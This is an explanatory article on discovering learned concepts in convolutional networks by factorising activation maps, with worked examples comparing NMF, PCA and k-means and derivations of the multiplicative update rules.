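# Finding concepts in convolutional networks by factorising their activation maps

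## What is being factorised, and why look for concepts as directions?

Concept discovery by matrix factorisation is a family of methods for finding out what a trained image-recognition network has learned to distinguish. An analyst runs a set of pictures through the network, collects in a table the numbers that one layer computes at every location of every picture, and approximates that table by the product of two much smaller ones. One lists a few patterns of activity, and the other gives the amount of each pattern at each location. If a pattern is strong wherever there is a wheel and weak everywhere else, the analyst reads it as a concept of "wheel" that the network has learned, even though nobody labelled the wheels in the pictures.

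The methods were developed mainly for convolutional networks, the standard architecture for computer vision in the 2010s, and most of the evidence about them comes from those networks. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies a closely related method to the activations of language models.

### From an image to a table of numbers

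A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer contains filters, which are small blocks of numbers learned in training that cover, say, three by three neighbouring positions. At each position on the grid, the network multiplies each of the filter's numbers by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The result is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. The results from one filter at all positions form a *channel*, so a layer with c filters has c channels. Most of these networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer processes these channels just as the first layer processed red, green and blue.

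Pooling steps between the layers shrink the grid, while the number of channels usually grows. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, a network common in this literature, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14 locations with 512 channels. This h by w by c block of numbers is the layer's *activation map*. The c numbers at one location make up an *activation pixel*, and the factorisation takes these activation pixels as its input.

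Each activation pixel depends on a limited part of the image, its *receptive field*. A three-by-three filter in the first layer covers three by three image pixels, a second such filter on top of it covers five by five, and pooling widens the region faster. An activation pixel therefore describes one patch of the image with c numbers. The patch is large enough for an edge or a colour in early layers, and for a head or a wheel in deep layers. This calculation somewhat overstates the size of the patch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, grouped patches by their activation pixels. In the deepest layer they examined, patches in the same group looked more alike inside a smaller "effective" receptive field, the region most responsible for the response, than across the whole theoretical one.

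The descriptions are comparable because the network applies the same filters everywhere. The number in channel 37 comes from the same filter wherever the patch lies and whichever photograph it comes from. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, so treated all activation pixels from all images as points in a single space with c dimensions. Stacked as rows, these points form a matrix A with N rows and c columns. Fifty photographs at the VGG-16 layer above give 50 × 14 × 14 = 9,800 rows of 512 numbers. The order of the rows does not affect the factorisation, and the analyst records it only to map the results back to their locations in the images. A does not have to contain every location. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, kept one randomly placed activation pixel from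 each of a million images.

Everything after the chosen layer is the *head*, which turns activations into a prediction. In many networks, the head can consist of just *global average pooling*, which averages each channel over all locations to give one vector of c numbers per image, and a linear layer, which converts that vector into a score for each class. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) recommends cutting the network so that the head contains only these two steps. Once the network is cut, an analyst can feed the head altered activations and see how the prediction changes.

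### Why not read the channels one at a time?

A layer is already divided into channels, so the obvious way to interpret it is to find what each channel responds to. This works surprisingly well. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a dataset of images with human annotations for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to whole scenes. They enlarged each channel's grid of activations to image size, marked the places where the value reached the channel's top 0.5 per cent, and measured how far the marked area overlapped with each annotated concept. Overlap was the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either. A channel counted as a detector of a concept if the overlap was above the low threshold of 0.04.

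They then randomly rotated the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. A rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it, so the number should have stayed about the same if every direction in channel space were equally meaningful.

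So the channels are not arbitrary axes. This is probably because the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which sets the channel axes apart from other directions. However, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that the more a unit's activity correlates with that of other units, the lower its interpretability score. Units that are interpretable on their own therefore tend to be those that are active alone, but Dey and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that neurons rarely fire in isolation.

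The main evidence against single channels comes from Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018). They began with a counting argument: a layer has a few hundred channels, and a complex scene may call for many more concepts than that, so some concepts would have to share channels. This argument is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many concepts a given network needs. Their experiment is stronger evidence. For each Broden concept, they found the best single channel of AlexNet and trained a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer. They then compared the two on held-out images, both at outlining the concept and at telling whether the image contained it.

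In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7 per cent of concepts in outlining and 88.1 per cent in classification. A combination can match any single channel by giving the other channels zero weight, so it should do worse only when it is poorly trained, and Fong and Vedaldi found that poor training explained the failures. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at classification in that layer, 103 had 20 or fewer positive training examples. The outlining test is also biased against single channels, because each channel could mark only its top 0.5 per cent of locations. This gives a single channel little chance of covering something as widespread as a colour, and the combination's gains reached a factor of four for colours. The classification test does not have this bias because it used averaged activations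 without a cutoff.

A concept can involve many channels. When Fong and Vedaldi outlined concepts using only the most heavily weighted of 256 channels, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most kinds of concept needed about 50. A single channel can also respond to several concepts. One AlexNet channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15 per cent of the first layer's channels were each the best available channel for 20 or more concepts.

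Wang and colleagues had reached a similar view three years earlier with a method closer to factorisation. They collected activation pixels from VGG-16 for one kind of vehicle at a time and clustered them without part labels. By their rough visual judgement, about 70 per cent of the clusters grouped patches that looked alike, compared with about 30 per cent of single filters. They also measured detection of marked points on cars, such as headlights and wheels. The best clusters reached a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the best single filters and 0.58 for a classifier trained on the labelled points.

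These results are compatible with *Network Dissection*. A single channel is a far better place to look for a concept than a random mixture of channels, and a well-chosen mixture is usually better still. Fong and Vedaldi's weights fit this pattern, since for about 80 per cent of concepts in the deeper layers, the channels that did well alone also received large weights in the combination. The remaining problem is how to choose the mixtures when there are no labels to train on.

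### The working assumption

Factorisation assumes that a convolutional network learns few relevant concepts and that a linear combination of filters can represent each of them, as stated in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024). Under this assumption, the information about a concept is spread across channels, and an activation pixel is a sum of the concepts present in its patch.

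Suppose a layer had only four channels, with "wheel" as the pattern (2, 0, 1, 0) and "grass" as the pattern (0, 3, 1, 0). A patch with the activation pixel (4, 3, 3, 0) would then be two parts wheel and one part grass. The third channel is active for both concepts, so we can't tell them apart from that channel alone, but we can by using the full patterns.

In general, k such patterns m₁ to m_k, called *components*, approximate an activation pixel a as

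a ≈ w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_k m_k,

where the *weight* w_j is the amount of component j at that location. For all the activation pixels at once this becomes A ≈ WM. The matrix M has k rows and c columns and holds the components. The matrix W has N rows and k columns and holds the weights. The analyst sets k, and an algorithm then looks for the W and M that leave the smallest squared error. With ten components, the 5 million numbers of the fifty-photograph example shrink to about 103,000.

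A concept in this scheme is a *direction* in channel space. The proportions among the channels identify a concept such as "wheel", and an activation pixel with twice as much of it lies twice as far along the same line. Linearity is a reasonable first guess because the next layer also computes weighted sums, so a single filter there can respond to a direction as easily as to a channel. Fong and Vedaldi found some semantic order among their learned directions. The nearest neighbour of "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Arithmetic on directions worked less well than its best-known examples suggest. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17. They named the linear form as a limitation of their method, and separate evidence is needed to establish whether concepts really are few and linear.

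### From labelled examples to factorisation

The first well-known concept directions were found using labelled images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called TCAV, in which the user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is the *concept activation vector*. TCAV then counts how many images of a class, such as zebras, would get a higher class score if their activations moved slightly in that direction. Schwalbe (2022) calls TCAV and Net2Vec the two cornerstones of the field in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*.

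TCAV flattens the whole activation map into one vector of h × w × c numbers. Stripes at the left edge and stripes at the right edge occupy different coordinates, so a concept's location cannot be separated from its direction. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent scores. A larger limitation is that users can test only the concepts they think of, so the tests will not reveal a network's reliance on anything else.

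Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed the need for concept labels. Their method, ACE, takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of fineness. It enlarges every segment to full image size, passes it through the network, and clusters the segments by their activations. It then discards outliers and ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. A user listing sensible concepts might well have missed the jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training images checked.

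The drawback is that an ordinary segmentation algorithm, which has no connection to the network, determines what can become a concept. Each segment also either belongs to a cluster or does not. Zhang and colleagues objected that discarding segments loses information, and that there is no way to get from the clusters back to the prediction they are supposed to explain.

Factorising the activation pixels themselves avoids the segmentation step, and the idea is older than ACE. In *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning* (2017), Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative entries in W or M, to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19. They factorised one image's activations at a time, with five or seven components, mainly to find salient regions. They then cut out those regions and used a separate clustering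 step to match them across images.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article by Chris Olah and colleagues, also used NMF on single images, but for a more practical reason. Hundreds of channels at every location are too many for a person to look at, so it reduced them to a handful of groups. According to the article, groups fitted to one image would not work for another.

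Collins and colleagues got past this in the same year by stacking the activation pixels of several images before factorising, so that the images shared one set of components. In pictures of a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. Two components separated her midsection from her limbs, three divided arms from legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. As few as five images were enough, and the method also found coherent parts in pictures of the pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which the network had not been trained to classify. Kolouri and colleagues had already applied NMF to the activations of a trained network in a workshop paper a year earlier, although Collins and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed this before. The workshop paper did not share components across images, which is what allows a component to represent something more general than a region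 of one photograph.

The remaining step was to connect the components to predictions. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ACE around factorisation and called the result ICE, for invertible concept-based explanations. They replaced image segments with activation pixels, and clustering with NMF. Multiplying W by M gives an approximate activation map, so the analyst can run it through the head and measure how much of the original prediction is preserved.

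The method is appealing because it needs no concept labels and still returns a direction and a map for every concept. The direction is a row of M, which an analyst can compare with other directions or test on the head. The matching column of W, laid out over the grid and enlarged to image size, gives a *weight map* that highlights where the component occurs in each image. A person has to name the concept by looking at the highlighted regions and deciding what, if anything, they have in common.

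## How are the components and weights computed?

Before factorising, an analyst has to choose a layer, a set of images and the number of components. The method does not change the network, because it only does arithmetic on the network's activations.

The choice of layer affects which kinds of concept can appear. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where the concepts are most likely to be objects and their parts. Mikriukov and colleagues also used deep layers, which they chose by subjective assessment. But a layer can be too deep. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT* that a classifier has to bring all the images of a class together by its final layer, so different concepts blend along the way. When a person can't make sense of a component, their method takes the 10 per cent of image regions where it is strongest and factorises those regions again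 at an earlier layer.

The images form the *probing set*, and the components can only describe what occurs in them. Zhang and colleagues used images of one class at a time so that the recurring patterns would be parts of that class, such as a dog's eyes, mouth and ears. Fel and colleagues also worked class by class, but selected the images that the network had assigned to the class, including misclassified ones. They wanted to explain the network rather than the labels, and using only correctly classified images would have hidden its mistakes.

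### The procedure, with sizes

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last block of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, produces an activation map of 7 by 7 locations with 2,048 channels. With 50 such photographs, stacking the activations at each location as rows gives a matrix A with 2,450 rows and 2,048 columns, or 5,017,600 entries.

With k = 10, the weight matrix W has 2,450 × 10 = 24,500 entries, and the component matrix M has 10 × 2,048 = 20,480. Together they hold 44,980 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as A. An algorithm adjusts these numbers to bring the product WM as close to A as it can.

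To make the weight maps, the analyst cuts each column of W into 50 blocks of 49 values, arranges each block as a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges it. This gives one map for each component in each photograph, 500 in all.

A much smaller case makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that a layer has three channels and that a single image gives a map of two by two locations. The activation pixels are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) in the top row, and (2, 2, 2) and (4, 2, 0) in the bottom row. Two components reproduce all four of them:

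m₁ = (2, 1, 0) and m₂ = (0, 1, 2).

The weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). For instance, the third pixel is m₁ + m₂, and the fourth is 2m₁. The weight map of m₁ has 1 and 0 in its top row and 1 and 2 in its bottom row. The map of m₂ has 0 and 1 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row.

This example started with the components and computed the pixels from them. An algorithm is given only the pixels and the number k, and has to find the components and weights.

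### What the algorithm minimises

The measure of closeness is the *Frobenius norm* of the *residual* A − WM, which is the part of the activations that the components do not reproduce. To calculate it, square every entry of the residual, add up the squares and take the square root. The task is then

minimise ‖A − WM‖ over W and M,

with extra conditions on W and M that depend on the method. Minimising the norm, its square or half its square gives the same answer, and the proofs usually use half the square because it makes the derivatives tidier.

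Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gives two reasons why the squared error is popular. It suits data with Gaussian noise, and its exact minimum can be found efficiently when no further conditions are placed on W and M. He adds that Gaussian noise is not always a reasonable assumption for non-negative data, especially when the data contain many zeros. Activations after a ReLU often do, so the squared error is partly a choice of convenience. It also gives large errors much more weight, since an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1. The factorisation can therefore miss a concept that produces only faint activations without adding much to the total error.

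### An exact solution for orthogonal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for directions at right angles to each other along which the data vary most. It computes them with the *singular value decomposition*, which finds the direction of length 1 that accounts for as much of the total squared size of A as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping only the first k directions gives the truncated decomposition, and no other product of two matrices with the same k approximates A with a smaller squared error. These k directions are the rows of M. Because they have length 1 and are at right angles, the weights are W = AMᵀ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged.

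In the small example, the squared entries of A add up to 42. The first direction, about (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), accounts for 34.3 of this. The second, about (0.42, −0.23, −0.88), accounts for the remaining 7.7, which would be the squared error with k = 1. Together the two directions reproduce all four pixels exactly, as m₁ and m₂ do, but neither is m₁ or m₂.

Gillis notes that the truncated decomposition is strictly PCA only if the analyst first subtracts the average activation pixel from every row. The average here is (2, 1.5, 1), and subtracting it changes the first direction to about (0.85, 0.17, −0.50), which contrasts the pixels rich in m₁ with those rich in m₂. Mikriukov and colleagues subtract the average, but the formula Collins and colleagues give for PCA does not include this step. Components described as PCA in two papers can therefore differ.

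### Multiplicative updates for non-negative components

NMF minimises the same error, but requiring all entries to be non-negative makes the problem much harder. Finding the best solution is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Gillis mentions an algorithm for exact factorisations whose number of steps grows like the number of entries of A raised to the power k². For the ResNet50 example, that number would have about 670 digits.

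The problem is difficult because W and M are both unknown. If M is fixed, the squared error is a convex function of W, which means it is shaped like a bowl and any route downhill leads to the lowest value. The same is true of M when W is fixed, but the error is not convex in W and M together. For example, if W and M are single numbers w and m whose product should be 1, then (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both perfect, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. The error is therefore higher between two of its lowest points, which is impossible for a convex function.

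Practical algorithms therefore improve W while M stays fixed, then M while W stays fixed, and repeat. The best-known rules for doing so come from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. In the notation used here, they are

W ← W × (AMᵀ) / (WMMᵀ)

M ← M × (WᵀA) / (WᵀWM),

where the multiplication by the fraction and the division inside it work entry by entry. For a weight, the numerator measures how strongly the component matches the real activation pixel, and the denominator measures how strongly it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction has too little of the component, the fraction is above 1 and the weight grows. If it has too much, the weight shrinks. No entry can become negative, because the rules only ever multiply non-negative numbers.

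Suppose M already holds the right components and the weights for the pixel (2, 1, 0) start at (1, 1). The reconstruction is then (2, 2, 2), with a squared error of 5. The numerators are 5 and 1, and both denominators are 6, so the weights become 0.83 and 0.17 and the squared error falls to 0.22. Another update gives weights of 0.96 and 0.10, close to the true values of 1 and 0, and reduces the error to 0.05.

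### Why an update cannot raise the error

The rules are gradient descent with an unusual step size. Gradient descent lowers an error by subtracting from each number its slope times a step size. For the weights, the slope is WMMᵀ − AMᵀ. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, shows that if the step size for each weight is the weight divided by its entry in WMMᵀ, the positive part of the slope cancels the old weight, leaving only the multiplicative rule. Gradient descent is normally sure to lower the error only when its steps are small. These steps are not small, so Lee and Seung had to prove separately that they never increase the error.

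Their proof replaces the error with a simpler function that is never below it. Take one activation pixel a with weights w, and let f(w) be half of its squared error. Suppose that another function g equals f at the current weights and is at least as large as f everywhere else. Moving to the lowest point of g then cannot raise f, because

f(new) ≤ g(new) ≤ g(old) = f(old).

The remaining step is to find such a g whose lowest point is easy to calculate. The function f is a bowl whose curvature is the k by k matrix MMᵀ. Lee and Seung gave g the same height and slope as f at the current weights, but a different curvature K, which has (wMMᵀ)ⱼ / wⱼ as its jth diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Because of the zeros, g can be minimised for each weight separately, which gives the multiplicative rule.

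For g to stay above f, the matrix K must curve upwards at least as steeply as MMᵀ in every direction. Write a change in the weights as d, with dⱼ = wⱼvⱼ. Multiplying out gives

d(K − MMᵀ)dᵀ = ½ Σᵢⱼ (MMᵀ)ᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)².

Every factor on the right is zero or positive, because M and w have no negative entries and the last factor is a square. So the sum cannot be negative, and g cannot fall below f. The argument for M is the same with the two matrices exchanged. In the example above, the first update took f from 2.5 to 0.11, and g at the new weights was 0.33, between the two.

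The proof shows only that the error never rises. Lee and Seung wrote that repeated updates are guaranteed to reach a locally optimal factorisation, but Gillis explains why this can fail. The updates are multiplications, so an entry that reaches zero stays there, even if raising it would lower the error. The algorithm can then stall at a point that is not *stationary*, meaning that some small permitted change would still lower the error. Analysts avoid this problem by starting from positive entries and keeping them above a tiny positive value, or by resetting a zero when the slope shows that increasing it would reduce the error.

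The rules are still popular because they take two lines of code and consist almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. With k = 5, Collins and colleagues factorised the activations of more than 6,000 images at once on a single graphics card, in less than a millisecond per image.

### Alternating least squares

The other common approach is to solve each half of the problem completely instead of taking one step towards the solution. With M fixed, the analyst finds the k non-negative weights that reproduce each activation pixel with the least squared error. This is a *non-negative least squares* problem. For the 50 photographs, there are 2,450 such problems, one for every row of A, each with ten unknowns. With W fixed, there are 2,048 problems, one for every channel, again with ten unknowns each. The error cannot rise in either half, because the old values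 are among the permitted answers and the best answer is therefore at least as good.

*A Multilevel Approach For Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2010) notes that solving all these problems exactly takes a relatively large amount of computation. A variant that needs less, *hierarchical alternating least squares*, changes the weights of one component at a time while everything else stays fixed. To find the best value for a weight, it subtracts the other components' contributions from the pixel, multiplies the remainder by the component channel by channel, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the component's squared length. If the result is negative, it uses zero.

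For the pixel (2, 1, 0) and starting weights (1, 1), subtracting m₂ leaves (2, 0, −2). The dot product of this vector with m₁ is 4, and the squared length of m₁ is 5, so the first weight becomes 0.8. The same calculation, using the new first weight, gives 0.04 for the second. After one more round the weights are 0.992 and 0.0016, much closer to the true values than the 0.96 and 0.10 that two multiplicative updates gave. Unlike a multiplicative update, this formula can also set a weight to exactly zero and raise it again later.

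Fel and colleagues write that alternating minimisation eventually reaches a local minimum. The guarantee in the numerical literature is slightly weaker. According to *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011), the hierarchical method converges to a stationary point as long as no component or column of weights becomes entirely zero. None of these algorithms is guaranteed to find the best factorisation, so the components and weights can depend on the starting values.

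Analysts often take the starting values from a singular value decomposition instead of drawing them at random. According to Fel and colleagues, scikit-learn, a standard software library, does this before improving blocks of entries in turn. *FACE* (2025) starts in a similar way but adds to the objective a term that grows when the reconstructed activations lead to a different prediction from the originals. The multiplicative rules were not designed for this term, so the method takes ordinary gradient steps on W and M in turn and sets any negative entry to zero after each step.

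### Scoring a new image

The components are useful mainly because they can be reused on images outside the probing set. For a new image, the analyst keeps M fixed, collects the activation pixels A′ and solves only for the weights W′. With NMF, this takes one round of non-negative least squares, and because M is fixed, the problem is convex and any minimum is a global one. Fel and colleagues score new images this way, as do Zhang and colleagues, who run NMF with the components held constant.

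Mikriukov and colleagues give a shorter formula, W′ = A′·M. As printed, the matrices cannot be multiplied, because A′ has c columns and M has k rows. M should be transposed, giving W′ = A′Mᵀ. Even then, the formula gives the weights only if the components are *orthonormal*, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. PCA components are orthonormal, but NMF components almost never are, because two directions without negative entries are at right angles only if no channel is nonzero in both.

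In the small example, m₁ and m₂ share the middle channel, and the plain products differ from the weights for every pixel:

| Activation pixel | Weights of m₁ and m₂ | Plain products with m₁ and m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 5 and 1 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 5 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 6 and 6 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 10 and 2 |

The pixel (2, 1, 0) contains no m₂ at all, but its product with m₂ is 1. Ordinary least squares removes the overlap by multiplying the products by the inverse of MMᵀ:

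W′ = A′Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

For this pixel, the correction turns 5 and 1 back into 1 and 0.

The difference can change what a map highlights as well as its scale. Zhang and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and highlight the locations above 0.5. The first and third pixels contain the same amount of m₁, and the true weights put both at exactly 0.5. The plain products put them at 0.44 and 0.56, so the map would highlight the third pixel but not the first. Mikriukov and colleagues extracted their concepts with Zhang and colleagues' method, which solves for the weights, so their published maps may not contain this error, but a reader who implements the printed formula for NMF would introduce it.

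Least squares without the non-negativity condition can return negative weights, which NMF doesn't allow. For a new pixel (2, 0, 0), it returns 0.83 and −0.17. Replacing −0.17 with zero doesn't give the best non-negative weights, because the best weight for m₁ alone is 0.8, not 0.83. Fel and colleagues rejected the pseudo-inverse, which gives the ordinary least-squares answer, because it ignores the non-negativity condition.

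No scoring method can detect a concept that is missing from M. For example, a new pixel (0, 3, 0) has a pattern unlike either component, but non-negative least squares still gives it a weight of 0.5 for each. The reconstruction is (1, 1, 1), and the residual has a squared size of 6, compared with 9 for the pixel itself. The location would look like a weak mixture of two familiar concepts on the weight maps. An analyst who scores images unlike the probing set should therefore check the residual as well as the weights.

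### Reading a weight map

A 7 by 7 map has one number for every 32 by 32 block of a 224-pixel photograph. Collins and colleagues enlarge it with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps by blending the nearest values. This makes the map look smooth but adds no information, and they describe the highlighted regions as blobs that do not align perfectly with the objects. To sharpen the outlines, they added a separate step that adjusts the map using the original image. The sharpened outlines therefore come partly from the photograph's colours and edges rather than from the layer.

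Brightness is also easy to misread, because doubling a component and halving its weights leaves WM unchanged. For example, a weight of 2 for (2, 1, 0) gives the same result as a weight of 1 for (4, 2, 0). An analyst can compare one component's weights across locations and images, but can compare the weights of different components only after scaling the components to a common length. Rescaling each map separately to run from 0 to 1 prevents comparison between images too, because the strongest location in every image then looks equally strong.

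### Pixels or crops as rows

So far, each row of A has been one activation pixel. Fel and colleagues instead take random crops from each image, enlarge each crop to the network's normal input size, and run it through the network. They then apply global average pooling to the crop's activation map, which gives one row of c numbers, and factorise A with NMF as before.

Later work still uses patches. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) takes 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels from each of 100 images per network, which gives 1,600 rows. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) also factorises patch activations with NMF, then freezes the components and uses them in a new image classifier.

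One reason Fel and colleagues give for the change is that factorising single locations leads to localised concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image would count as a different concept from grass at the top. The factorisation doesn't have this effect, because the components don't depend on the order of the rows of A. Reordering the rows of A and W in the same way only reorders the entries of the residual, so the error stays the same. Collins and colleagues call A a "bag of features" for this reason. In the small example, turning the grid upside down would turn the weight maps upside down and leave m₁ and m₂ unchanged.

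Grass at the top and grass at the bottom can therefore end up in different components only if the network gives them different channel values. This may well happen, because grass near the top of a photograph is usually farther from the camera and has a finer texture. One patch of grass may also have sky in its receptive field, and another someone's feet. Networks also commonly pad the edges of an image with zeros, which affects the values near the border. In all these cases, the network produces the difference and the factorisation only reflects it. Crops would remove some of these influences, such as the surroundings, but not the difference in texture.

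A crop of grass contains only grass, whereas an activation pixel over grass also reflects what is nearby. People can also look at the crops with the highest weights without interpreting a blurred map. But the network has to process enlarged fragments, which may be unlike anything it saw in training. Fel and colleagues argue that modern networks train on crops anyway, and *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* gives the same reason for treating its patches as normal input. This argument is weaker for networks trained without crops.

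Crops also require more computation than whole images. With 100 images and 16 patches each, the network must run 1,600 times to produce 1,600 rows. Running it once on each whole image would give 4,900 activation pixels at a 7 by 7 layer.

Pooling averages the activation pixels of a crop, which also averages their weights. In the small example, the four pixels would become the single row (2, 1.5, 1), with weights 1 and 0.5. The components that explained the pixels still explain the average, but they are harder to recover from averages alone because concepts that usually occur together in a crop are mixed before the factorisation starts.

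Since a pooled row has no locations, its weights cannot be laid out as a map. To show where a concept occurs, Fel and colleagues calculate how much a component's weight would change if each image pixel changed slightly. The weight comes from solving a least-squares problem, so this requires differentiating the solution. They obtain the derivative from the conditions that any solution must satisfy, which avoids tracing every step of the solver. Scikit-learn does not return all the quantities this needs, so they wrote their own solver. The resulting *concept attribution map* shows which image pixels influence the weight, whereas an ordinary weight map shows where in the layer the component is present.

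### When position does matter

A factorisation takes position into account if each row describes a whole image instead of one location. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, flatten each image's activation map into one row, so that a channel's values at the top left and bottom right are in separate columns. Turning an image upside down would then produce a different row, and grass at the top could become a separate concept from grass at the bottom.

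They gave up the shared channel space in order to analyse several kinds of data together. Their method factorises the images' raw colour values and the activations of several layers at the same time, with the same weights for all of them. In the notation used here, it looks for one W such that

D ≈ WP and Aₗ ≈ WMₗ for every layer l,

where D holds the colour values, with one row per image, and P holds a pattern of colour values for each component. (The method treats red, green and blue as three separate tables, which D stands for here.) The objective adds up the squared errors of all these approximations, plus a penalty on large entries. The algorithm uses Lee and Seung's multiplicative rules. When it updates W, it sums the numerators and the denominators over all the tables, so every layer and the images themselves have a say in the weights.

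Each component links a group of images, a set of neurons in every layer and a pattern of image pixels. In *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis tested the method with 20 components on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They named the components after the classes, and the broader groups of classes, whose images had the largest weights. A component in this method is therefore closer to a type of picture than to a part of an object, such as a wheel. Its pixel pattern is an average over whole images, so it does not show where anything lies in a particular image.

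## How do PCA, NMF and clustering differ in what they find?

PCA, NMF and clustering can return quite different components from the same activations, even though all three try to minimise the same squared error. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, traced the differences to the conditions that each method places on the weights and components. They treat all three as cases of *dictionary learning*, in which a limited set of patterns has to reproduce a large set of data through weighted sums. Each method minimises ‖A − WM‖² under one of these conditions:

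| Method | Condition | What a reconstructed activation pixel can be |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | One of the k components |
| PCA | MMᵀ = I | Any sum or difference of components |
| NMF | W ≥ 0 and M ≥ 0 | Any sum of components with non-negative weights |

K-means divides the activation pixels into k groups and uses the average of each group, called its *centroid*, as a component. In the PCA condition, I is the identity matrix, so every component has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The framework also covers sparse autoencoders, which use a small neural network to compute W and allow only a few non-zero weights per row.

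With two components in a space of three channels, PCA can reconstruct a pixel as any point on a plane. NMF is limited to the wedge between its two components, and k-means to two points.

### The same four pixels under each method

The four activation pixels in the previous section's example are m₁ = (2, 1, 0), m₂ = (0, 1, 2), m₁ + m₂ = (2, 2, 2) and 2m₁ = (4, 2, 0).

PCA starts by subtracting the average pixel, (2, 1.5, 1). Multiplying the transpose of the resulting table by the table itself gives a matrix that records how the channels vary together:

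| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Channel 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 3 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The diagonal adds up to 13, the total variation. The PCA directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. The first, found earlier, is about (0.85, 0.17, −0.50) and accounts for 10.8 of the 13, or 83 per cent. The second, about (0.34, 0.55, 0.76), accounts for the rest.

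With k = 2, the three methods give these weights:

| Activation pixel | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.41 and −1.04 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 1, 2) | −2.28 and −0.19 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (2, 2, 2) | −0.41 and 1.04 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2.28 and 0.19 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The first PCA direction contrasts m₁ with m₂, so adding one unit of m₁ to a pixel raises its weight by 1.87, while adding one unit of m₂ lowers it by 0.83. The first and third pixels contain the same amount of m₁, but their weights are 0.41 and −0.41. The second direction doesn't separate the components either, because its weight rises with both of them. PCA reproduces the pixels exactly, but neither of its maps shows where m₁ is.

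NMF recovers m₁ and m₂ themselves, apart from their scale. To reproduce all four pixels exactly, its two components must lie in the same plane as m₁ and m₂, so each has the form

a·m₁ + b·m₂ = (2a, a + b, 2b).

A negative a would make the first channel negative, and a negative b would do the same to the third, so every permitted component is m₁, m₂ or a mixture of the two. The data include pixels of pure m₁ and pure m₂, which mixtures cannot produce without negative weights, so the components must also be pure. This example is unusually favourable, because real activations may not contain a pure pixel for every concept.

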